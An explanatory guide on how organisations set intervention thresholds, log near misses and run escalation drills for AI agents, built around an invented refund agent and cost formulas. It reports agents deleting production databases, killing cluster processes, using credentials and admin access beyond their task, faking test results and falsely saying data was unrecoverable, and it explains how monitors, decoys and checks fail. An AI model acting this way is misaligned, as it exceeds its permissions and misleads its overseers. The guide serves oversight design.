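# Intervention thresholds, near-miss capture and escalation drills for organisations deploying AI agents

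## What it means to intervene in an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal. It runs commands, makes payments, sends messages and edits databases, often for long stretches with nobody watching. An organisation that deploys one has to decide when to stop it or ask a person, how to learn from failures that almost happened, and how to practise its response to actual failures.

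In one near miss at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude tried during a long-running session to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster of computers). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the processors that train AI models. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists two more actions that the same check prevented at the company. Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of an account when a user wanted read-only access to billing. In all three cases, Claude then found a safer way or went back to the user.

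The check examined a tool call, which is one request from the model to a piece of software to do one thing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses tool calls as its unit partly because they are easy to count, but a single call is hard to judge. Engineers kill processes every day, for example, so a command to kill one isn't necessarily a problem. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which describes a similar check for the coding tool Cursor, starts from the point that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another, depending on what the user wanted and what happens if the agent is wrong. Judging that takes more of the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task. Even the trajectory can mislead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent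 that finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight, although success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

Anthropic had built the model and the check, and had put the agent to work itself. A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to work, may well have bought the model from someone else. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), in its companion report on agent risks, divides the duties between the parties. Developers build the controls that pause, redirect and shut down an agent, and place them outside the agent's own reasoning so that it cannot tamper with them. Deployers set the thresholds for using those controls, in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs has to undo the agent's effects. That may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, so they should agree beforehand who will do it.

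Suppose a retailer sets up an agent that issues refunds and edits customer records. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them would do harm if nothing stopped them, such as paying the same refund twice or overwriting one customer's address with another's. These figures are invented, but the work is realistic. Anthropic sketches a sample test in which an agent must verify a customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation.

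If the retailer never intervenes, it suffers 10 harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year. If a person must approve every action, and each approval takes 30 seconds (also an invented figure), reviewing takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Of the 10,000 actions they review each day, 9,990 are harmless.

### From logging to undoing

An intervention is any act that changes what the agent does next. A trigger is the stated condition that sets off a stated intervention, and a threshold is the value at which the trigger fires. Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve any refund above $200. The threshold is $200, the trigger is a refund that exceeds it, and the intervention is to ask the reviewer, the person who decides whether to approve the refund. Less clear-cut conditions need a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that inspects the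 agent's actions and raises alerts or blocks them.

The options run from mild to severe, and each costs something when it turns out that nothing was wrong:

| Intervention | What it means for the refund agent | Cost when it was not needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Record the refund and the reason for it | Storage, and the time of whoever reads the log |
| Ask | Hold the refund until a reviewer decides | The reviewer's attention, and a customer's wait |
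| Block one action | Refuse the refund and tell the agent why | A retry, or a customer who goes without money owed |
| Pause | Stop the agent where it stands and keep its work | Every customer in the queue waits, some with half-edited records |
| Terminate | End the session | All unfinished work in the session |
| Revoke access | Withdraw the agent's payment credentials | All refunds stop until someone restores the credentials |
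| Reverse the damage | Restore records from a saved copy, recover payments where possible | Staff hours, and the loss of correct edits made since the copy |

Logging does not change what the agent does next, so strictly speaking it is not an intervention. It belongs in the table because the other rows depend on it. For example, people cannot undo an action without a record of it.

The difference between blocking an agent's action and terminating its session is larger than it looks. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an action blocked, it receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, so a needless block usually leads to a single retry. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that ending the session at every needless block would badly disrupt long tasks. The software hands the decision to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in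 one session. If the agent is running unattended, the software terminates the process instead.

The burden of an agent's question depends on who is free to answer it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) starts with two coding agents that have paused with questions for the same person. An agent can reduce the delay by asking early and working on other parts of the task while it waits, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The paper also mentions the restaurant booking company OpenTable, which can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. Escalating less often shortens the queue but doesn't reduce the number of harmful actions, so the risk rises at busy times.

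For severe interventions, recent guidance mainly recommends steps between letting the agent run and killing it. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, whose "containment ladder" starts by limiting the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and reserves an irreversible kill switch for critical cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. How severe the intervention should be depends partly on the action's blast radius, which is how much damage it could do if it went wrong. For example, an action that affects two thousand pods justifies a harsher response than an action that affects one.

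Reversal works only if someone prepared for it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin without permission, and that the data could be restored from saved checkpoints. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes data deletion as irreversible, along with payments and sent messages. Both can be right, because whether deleted data can be restored depends on the backups. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. Claude made those estimates, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing things is routine. For an agent that pays out money, the share of irreversible actions will be much higher.

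### Asking too often and too seldom

Escalation means passing a decision from the agent, or from a junior reviewer, to someone with more authority or knowledge. Over-escalation means sending people decisions that did not need their input. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 97% of these requests. Asking may still have been useful, since the other 3% may have been the requests that mattered. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that many people were approving the single requests by reflex, which seems the most likely explanation.

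Under-escalation lets actions proceed that a person should have seen first. In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials failed. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, did not know a token made for managing web domains could delete a storage volume, and that Railway's system asked for no confirmation. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production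 environment after acting autonomously* describes hours of disruption and bookings that staff had to reconstruct by hand, though Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. By the agent's own account afterwards, its instructions already warned against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but that warning was not a trigger because no software enforced it.

The agent at PocketOS chose, at least implicitly, to act without asking. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that every tool call contains an implicit choice to act rather than seek guidance. The hypothetical refund agent makes that choice 10,000 times a day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should determine when an action needs human approval.

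They cannot get rid of both errors by picking a better threshold, though, if the scores of harmful and harmless actions overlap. Suppose the retailer's monitor gives every refund a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and a reviewer sees everything above 0.8. Some harmful refunds look ordinary and score 0.6, while many harmless ones, such as a refund for an expensive sofa, score 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the harmful refunds at 0.6, but it would also send the reviewer every harmless refund between 0.5 and 0.8. Raising the threshold would send the reviewer fewer harmless refunds but let more harmful ones through.

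The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor or reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. When Anthropic added a second, more deliberate stage to its check, the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the miss rate on real cases of overreach rose from 6.6% to 17%. There is a similar trade-off when the agent itself asks for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for handing a problem to a person. The agents pressed on less often when they met faults they could not get past, but the tool also brought a risk that they would hand over faults they could have repaired themselves.

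A better monitor can reduce both errors because it separates the two groups of scores more clearly. Cursor may be an example. Some of its enterprise customers previously had about 40% of agent actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak report that a check that considers context blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted in about 7% of chats. These percentages have different bases, because the new check reviews only a small share of all actions, and Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. The figures are therefore good evidence that users are asked less often, but weak evidence that they are asked about the right actions.

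More reviewers also help, provided that they stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. The second guard's routine questions use up the attention that reviewers need for the dangerous action. The paper finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. Beyond that peak, over-escalation has the same result as under-escalation, because the reviewer approves the dangerous request without reading it. For the invented retailer, asking about all 10,000 actions would therefore probably not stop all 10 harmful ones.

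### How thresholds, near misses and drills connect

Triggers produce alerts and blocked actions. Many of these are false alarms, but some are near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. The pod deletion was a near miss, and blocking it saved the training jobs. The block will help later only if someone records it and works out what it implies for the rules.

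Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster, and another attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic's examples of what its check should block come from this log. To measure how much the check misses, the company also collected 52 real cases of overreach, from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in real work and a person to capture and label the attempt. Deployers that discard records of blocked actions therefore lose their scarcest data for setting thresholds.

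Organisations can learn the same lessons from actual damage, but with greater losses. According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Railway added a delay for confirmation before deletions only after PocketOS had lost its database.

A drill is a planned rehearsal of detecting, escalating, stopping and recovering from an agent failure. It tests whether anyone acts when a threshold is crossed, which setting thresholds and keeping logs cannot ensure. A seeded test is narrower. It places a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in normal work to see whether it is caught. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritising the review of cases in which guardrails fired or human reviewers denied an action. Separately, it recommends testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. The two recommendations belong together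 because the reviewed cases are the most realistic scripts a drill could have.

At the invented retailer, the loop might run like this. The agent misreads a decimal point and tries to refund $4,000 on a $40 order. The $200 rule holds the payment, a reviewer refuses it, and the near miss goes into the log. Someone reading the entry notices that the rule caught the mistake only because the refund was over $200. The same mistake on a $1.50 greeting card would have paid out $150 without review. So the retailer adds a trigger that compares each refund with the price of the order. Then, on a Sunday evening with one reviewer on duty, the retailer submits a dummy refund larger than its order and times how long the alert takes to reach somebody with the authority to suspend the agent's payments.

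## Which events should trigger an intervention

Both of the retailer's rules so far, the $200 limit and the comparison with the order price, apply to one refund at a time. Such rules are easy to build and explain, but they miss harm that builds up over many actions. Deployers can add triggers based on the whole session, the agent's assignment, a monitor's score or a file planted as bait. They can also let people step in when something looks wrong, although people disagree a good deal about when that is.

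### Rules for single actions

A rule for single actions applies to each tool call before it runs. The trigger is usually the amount of money involved, whether anyone can undo the action, how much it could affect, or where data is going. For the refund agent, triggers might include a refund above $200, a permanent deletion, an edit to more than 50 records at once, or an email that sends customer data outside the company. Such rules catch large, obvious mistakes whatever the agent's reasons. A rule that held every deletion of a storage volume would have saved PocketOS's database.

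Ordinary code should make the final decision. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns that a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent can fall for the same trick. For example, a customer who writes "this refund is pre-approved" might persuade a model to allow a $450 refund, but code that checks the amount against a $200 threshold would still flag it.

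As a baseline, AWS lets agents read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk edits, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages. This would take up a lot of reviewers' time at the retailer, whose agent mostly makes payments and edits. To reduce that work, AWS allows a reviewer to approve a narrow pattern once, such as refunds below $50 to the card that paid for the order. Later actions that fit the pattern then go ahead without further approval. AWS advises against approving a whole type of action with no limits on the details, because that removes oversight from every action of that type.

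These rules fail when context matters, as when a $900 refund is correct because the sofa arrived broken, or a $30 refund is wrong because the customer is a fraudster. They also cover only the actions somebody thought to list, and PocketOS's founder had little reason to list a deletion he did not know the token allowed. Software also has to apply the rules at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, which lets an attacker reach account functions that should need a fresh check for each request.

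### Harm that builds up over a session

Suppose someone with a stolen login asks the refund agent for 30 refunds of $190 on 30 old orders. Each refund is below $200 and below the price of its order, but together they cost $5,700. A cumulative limit catches this because it applies to the running total.

Some harmful sequences of actions have no total to count. The agent might change the email address on an account, then the saved payment card, then send a refund to the new card. Support staff do each of these things every day, but in that order they look like account theft. A trigger can catch the theft only if it checks the last step against a record of the first two.

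Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorise tasks, software checks single operations, and harm shows up in outcomes. A log can therefore hold dozens of approvals without showing what outcome they were leading to.

Huang's main example is the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, which fits the argument less well than the essay suggests. Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders, and posted about it as he went. Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, reconstructs the events from those posts:

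- On 13 July, the agent overwrote the app's database without asking and added invented people to it.
- On 14 July, Lemkin again caught it making up data.
- On 16 July, the agent conceded that it had faked test results.
- On 18 July, Lemkin found the production database empty, although he had told the agent to change nothing without approval.

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the affected company's own account, reports the loss of 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had run destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. SaaStr had not realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he posted on 19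 July that the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating development databases from live ones.

Huang writes that the agent fabricated 4,000 user records to cover the damage. The Register lists those records among the agent's other errors without connecting them to the deletion, and Rebholz's account places invented people in the database five days before it. A destructive command on live data during a freeze calls for a hard stop, although Huang holds that no single action did, and a simple rule enforced outside the agent would have caught it. Some details remain uncertain because, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" is weak evidence, since a language model will produce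 a plausible reason whenever it is asked for one.

The case is better evidence that warnings can arrive early. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of how promptly monitors step in, defines the window for intervening as the time from the first clear sign of risk to the last step before irreversible harm. By that definition, Lemkin's window opened on 13 July. A trigger that withdrew write access after three unrequested changes or invented results in a week would have fired before the deletion, though such a trigger is easy to write with hindsight. Lemkin instead responded to breaches with more instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count. On 20 July, after the recovery, the agent broke the freeze again.

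### Fixed limits and limits that scale with the task

The simplest cumulative limit is a maximum number of steps, such as 20, after which the agent is stopped. Low limits seem to be common. TinyFish's *The intervention horizon as a design parameter* cites a field study of 86 production agent systems, 68% of which ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. A fixed limit is easy to enforce and caps the cost of an agent stuck in a loop.

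A limit of 20 steps can be too low for some tasks and too high for others. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) replayed five runs in which coding agents worked on bugs in astropy, a software library for astronomers. The runs took between 28 and 59 actions, so a limit of 20 would have interrupted all five, including a 56-action run that fixed its bug. If a normal refund takes six steps (an invented figure), the same limit would let the refund agent flounder for another 14 steps before anyone looked.

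A scaled limit is set relative to what the task normally needs. The retailer could ask for a review when a refund takes more than 18 steps, three times the median. For a job that corrects 400 addresses, a limit of three edits per record works better than one large total, because it catches an agent that is stuck on a single customer.

If limits scale with the size of the task, an agent that estimates the size sets its own limit. The estimate should come from the request or from past records instead. Scaling every limit would also allow more damage on bigger tasks, so it makes sense to scale the limits on effort, such as steps and time, and fix the limits on harm, such as money paid out and records deleted. If a product recall makes $50,000 of refunds legitimate in one day, a manager can raise the refund limit for that day.

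Running totals also need a time window. A total that never resets will cross any limit if the session lasts long enough, and the trigger then indicates only that the agent has done a lot of work.

### Departures from the task

An agent can do harm within its permissions and limits by acting outside its assigned task. In another of the joint guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

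A trigger for this compares the agent's assignment with the tools it uses and the records it opens. If the refund agent's task concerns one order, opening fifty other customers' records should raise an alert. At PocketOS, such a trigger could have fired when the agent tried to access production storage.

A trigger that fires when an agent departs from its assignment works poorly if the assignment is vague. "Sort out this customer's complaint" covers almost any action, and Huang argues that an instruction with no specifiable outcome amounts to a licence. The trigger also raises false alarms over legitimate detours, such as checking a courier's records to confirm a return.

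The assignment has to be stored outside the agent's memory. Huang recounts that a researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

### A monitor's score

A monitor can base its score on the whole trajectory, so it can catch behaviour that is hard to put into a rule, such as a customer spending twenty messages talking the agent out of the returns policy. A deployer can calculate the threshold from how bad a missed problem and a false alarm would each be. These triggers have weaknesses besides overlapping scores.

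If a trigger depends on a score that cannot fall, it will keep firing once the score passes the threshold. Modgil ran five coding runs through software that models the emotions a human developer would feel in the agent's place, with a trigger at a frustration level of 0.7 out of 1. In every run, frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it. In the longest run, the trigger fired on 80% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to agents never recovering from difficulty, but a later erratum traced it to the software, whose decay function had never run and whose eight rules could not lower the score. The result therefore tells us little about agents. Before relying on a monitor, a deployer can check for this fault by feeding it a run in which the agent gets into trouble and recovers, and seeing whether the score comes down. Modgil suggests triggers that respond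 to how fast a score rises and then stay quiet for a while, but did not test them.

Another problem is inconsistency. When Modgil had Claude judge the 56-action run, it called for the agent to step back and reconsider at 6 actions in one pass and at 13 in another, with identical settings.

Intervening may not help, even when the prediction of failure is correct. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) finds that interventions can disrupt runs that would have succeeded. It recommends a pilot to measure how many failing runs an intervention rescues and how many otherwise successful runs it spoils.

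### Decoys and silent monitors

A decoy is a file, record or credential that looks real but that no legitimate task would use. The retailer could plant a fake administrator password in a settings folder, or create an account for a customer who does not exist. The trigger only has to detect whether anyone has used the decoy. False alarms should be rare, so an alert justifies waking someone.

At PocketOS, a decoy token might have exposed the agent's use of stray credentials before any damage, if the agent had tried the decoy first. Decoys don't detect harm that involves no snooping, such as paying the same refund twice, and a capable agent may recognise them. Agents often search whole folders for innocent reasons, so using a planted password is much stronger evidence of misuse than opening the file that contains it.

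All of these triggers depend on software that can break. A crashed monitor sends no alerts, just like a working monitor with nothing to report. The usual remedy is for the monitor to send a regular signal to a separate system, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. But a monitor can also keep running and detect nothing. In Modgil's test, the smallest model, gpt-5.4-mini, returned a verdict on all 56 actions and never called for an intervention. Only a seeded test would expose a monitor like that. The joint guidance recommends using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs, which the agents should not be able to write to. The drawback of treating monitor failure as a trigger is that an unreliable monitor will keep stopping the agent for no good reason.

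### A person's own judgement

People watching an agent can act on anything they see, including signs that nobody thought to list in advance, and their judgment may be the only trigger available for new kinds of failure. But two sensible people watching the same agent may disagree about when to step in.

Modgil tested this with three annotators, who each labelled all 56 actions of the run in which the agent eventually fixed the bug. They used the same written rubric and saw neither each other's labels nor any monitor's output. For each action, they could call for the agent to pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it was unsure about. Under the rubric, intervention was supposed to be the exception, but one annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions. Modgil discarded those labels and had the annotator start again with a clearer brief.

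In the final labels, the annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action received a flag from all three, and only six received flags from two. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators who agreed most did so on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, mostly because both flagged few actions. Two people who flagged 8 and 6 actions at random would agree on about 78%. The pair's kappa is (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The other pairs scored 0.09 and −0.18. The pair with the negative score agreed less often than chance would predict because they never flagged the same action. For all three annotators, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for larger groups, was 0.047, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. They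 agreed little better on which intervention to use. Alpha was 0.226 for reflection and −0.106 for clarification, and one annotator never called for a pause.

The exact figures are only weak evidence because they come from three people and one run. *DelegationBench* (2026) had three annotators decide for 156 scenarios whether an agent should act or hold back, and found an alpha of 0.543, which fell to 0.437 when they chose among four options. That is much better, but still below 0.667. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator and a rule-based overseer reached a kappa of 0.900 on 60 episodes. Both intervened in half of the episodes, which is probably easier than picking a few moments out of 56. From these three results, I think agreement depends heavily on how precisely someone has defined the question.

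Suppose the retailer had put Modgil's three annotators in charge of stopping that run. If all three had to agree, they would never have stopped the agent. They would have stopped it 6 times if two had to agree, and 23 times if any one of them could stop it. With one annotator on duty at a time, there would have been 6 to 15 stops, depending on the rota. Judgement is therefore a reasonable trigger for mild interventions, such as a question or a short pause, where a needless one does little harm. Where a missed intervention could cause serious harm, the deployer needs a condition that software can check, so that the decision to intervene doesn't depend on who is watching.

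Written questions may make judgement more consistent. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) lists three: whether a problem threatens the task or is merely untidy, whether the agent has already noticed it and begun to recover, and what concrete loss an intervention would prevent. GPT-5.5 applied these criteria in the study, so the results are not evidence that the questions would make people agree more. The retailer would also have to change the first question, because an agent that pays a refund twice has still completed its task.

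The exact step may matter less than a reader would conclude from the kappa figures. Modgil's annotators and detectors flagged roughly the same stretch of the run, between actions 29 and 50. *PASTABench* counts an intervention anywhere within its window as timely, which is a fairer test of a reviewer than requiring them to pick the same step as a colleague. A deployer also should not tune a monitor to one person's labels, because the monitor would learn that person's habits.

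### The parts of a usable trigger

Lemkin's freeze had a condition, which was any change to the code or data, and little else. Nothing outside the agent checked the condition or responded to a breach. A usable trigger states six things: the condition, the source of the evidence, the response, the owner, the time limit, and what happens if nobody answers. Here are four for the refund agent, with invented figures throughout:

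| Part | Large refund | Refund above the price paid | Repeated refunds | Silent monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | A refund exceeds $200 | A refund exceeds what the customer paid for the order | Refunds to one card pass $500 in 24 hours | The monitor sends no signal for 60 seconds |
| Source of evidence | The payment request | The payment processor's record of the original charge | The payment processor's ledger | A separate server that listens for the signal |
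| Response | Escalate: hold the refund and ask a reviewer | Block outright, tell the agent why and alert the owner | Pause refunds to that card and escalate to the fraud team | Withdraw the agent's power to pay and edit |
| Owner | Refunds supervisor on shift | Payments manager on duty | Fraud analyst on duty | Engineer on call |
| Time limit | Two hours | Review by the next working day | One hour | Ten minutes |
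| If nobody answers | The request goes to the duty manager, and the refund stays on hold | The block stands | The pause stands, and the head of fraud gets a call | Access stays withdrawn, and the head of IT gets a call |

A trigger is more reliable when it checks records that the agent cannot edit. The refund agent edits customer records, so if the rule against refunding too much takes the order price from one of them, a mistaken edit could let an excessive refund through. The rule could instead use the payment processor's record, which the agent cannot edit.

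The owner should be one identifiable person at any time, because people who share an inbox can each assume that someone else is responding. That person also needs enough information to decide. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, and warns that review becomes a formality if they see only the proposed action. If nobody responds in time, the operation is typically blocked.

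If 60 refunds a day exceed the $200 trigger, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes half an hour, compared with about 83 hours to approve every action.

### What official guidance asks for

Most of these triggers appear in guidance that CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve in advance any high-impact actions, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but also want a person's approval when the stakes are high.

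The agencies also ask operators to compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, flag mismatches between its stated intentions and its behaviour, and use rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. The agent should stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this rules out an agent that pays out money and edits customer records.

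Other official documents make similar recommendations. In its January 2026 framework, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, calls for checkpoints where a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether that oversight still works. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by NIST, the American standards institute, with CISA and the National Security Agency, calls for a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement. It also calls for clear criteria for scoring the severity of incidents and near misses. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although it says the practices may apply to deployers too.

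The May guidance sets no numerical thresholds, understandably, since deployments differ so much. But the advice to stop and escalate when uncertain means little without a threshold, because a monitor is almost never completely certain.

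## Calculating where the threshold should lie

How sure an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on the cost of asking and the cost of being wrong. Let c be the cost of asking a person, including the reviewer's time and the customer's wait. Let L be the cost of a wrong action, and let p be the probability that the action is right. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, and the reviewer always decides correctly, the cost is c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

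c < (1 − p)L, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

The agent should ask when p, the probability that its action is right, is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a question and L is the cost of a wrong action. *Act or Escalate?* proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The threshold is 75% if a wrong action costs four times as much as a question, and 99% if it costs a hundred times as much.

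Suppose each question costs the retailer $1 and a wrong refund costs the amount paid out (both figures are invented). The agent should then ask about a $2 refund if it is less than 50% sure, a $20 refund if less than 95% sure, and a $200 refund if less than 99.5% sure. It should never ask about a refund below $1, because the question would cost more than the mistake. The retailer's existing rule, which sends every refund above $200 to a reviewer, ignores p. It would still be the best rule if the agent got one refund in 200 wrong regardless of the amount, since the expected loss on a $200 refund would then be $1, the cost of a question.

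The formula is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described when a pattern recognition system should reject a case instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that using the rule doesn't require an exact value of p. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%.

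Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out thresholds for cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. In one example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was legitimate. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%, so it will refuse many payments that are probably legitimate.

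Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If the retailer counts a fraudulent $50 refund as a $50 loss when the agent pays it and as a $50 saving when a reviewer stops it, it counts the same $50 twice and will set its threshold too high.

### What a biased estimate costs

If the agent always overestimates p by some amount b, the threshold is in effect lower by b, and the agent acts on cases it should have escalated. The table shows the effect for 1,000 unclear refunds whose true chances of being right are spread evenly between 90% and 100%. A question costs $1, a wrong refund costs $100, and all the figures are invented.

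| Agent's bias | Asks when the true p is below | Questions | Expected cost of wrong refunds | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 900 | $50 | $950 |
| 2 points too confident | 97% | 700 | $450 | $1,150 |
| 5 points too confident | 94% | 400 | $1,800 | $2,200 |
| 1 point or more too cautious | 100% | 1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

In this example, the extra cost of overconfidence grows with the square of the bias, so a 5-point bias costs about six times as much as a 2-point bias. Excess caution costs at most $50, which happens when the agent asks about everything. That limit holds only if the reviewer stays accurate through all 1,000 questions.

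A constant bias is easy to correct once measured, but an agent that is overconfident about address changes and too cautious about refunds is harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. The retailer could likewise set a separate threshold for each type of action.

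*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that, at the threshold where acting and asking cost the same, inaccurate estimates add an average cost per decision of at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. For the agent that is 5 points too confident, that limit is $5 per refund, and the actual extra cost in the table is $1.25. Shaikh concludes that improving the estimates matters more than refining the decision rule, and that the worst errors are the confident ones. In a simulation, Shaikh made up to 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a drop in escalations can mean that the agent is making more mistakes.

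Estimates can be correct on average and still fail to identify harmful actions. The refund agent is right 99.9% of the time, so if it reported 99.9% for every action, its average estimate would match its accuracy exactly. But with a threshold of 99%, it would never ask, and all 10 harmful actions would go through. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It rewards giving higher probabilities to right actions than to wrong ones.

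### When the reviewer can be wrong

The calculations so far assume a perfect reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption deliberately, to keep the analysis simple. Now let q be the probability that the reviewer decides correctly. Asking costs c plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, so the agent should ask when

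c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L, which is the same as p < q − c/L

Asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer's probability of being right exceeds the agent's by more than c/L. With L = 100c, the threshold is 0.99 for a perfect reviewer and 0.89 for one who is right 90% of the time.

This formula suits a reviewer who redoes the work from scratch, as in Shaikh's study, where a small model hands its task to a larger one. A person who only approves or refuses refunds is in a different position. Most of the refunds they see are already right, and wrongly refusing one usually costs much less than L. Suppose the reviewer stops a share h of the harmful refunds and approves all the good ones. Asking then prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)hL, so the agent should ask when

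p < 1 − c/(hL)

With h = 0.9 and L = 100c, the threshold is 98.9%, barely lower than for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of good refunds, and each of those refusals costs 10c in complaints and repeated work, the threshold falls to 98.3%. A retailer that used the first formula for its approvers would set the threshold at 89%, and the agent would issue many refunds that a reviewer should have checked.

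The reviewer's accuracy also varies from case to case. Shaikh tested the two models on 257 short programming tasks, and the larger one solved 81% of them. But of the 97 tasks that the smaller model failed, the larger one solved only 54, or 56%. Cases that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and a forged receipt that fools the agent may well fool a person. A deployer should therefore estimate q from the cases that the agent escalates, since a general test will overstate the reviewer's accuracy on them.

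### Setting the threshold and the workload together

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists workload, interface design, familiarity and time among the factors that change how well human approval works. The threshold determines the workload, so q depends partly on the threshold it is used to calculate.

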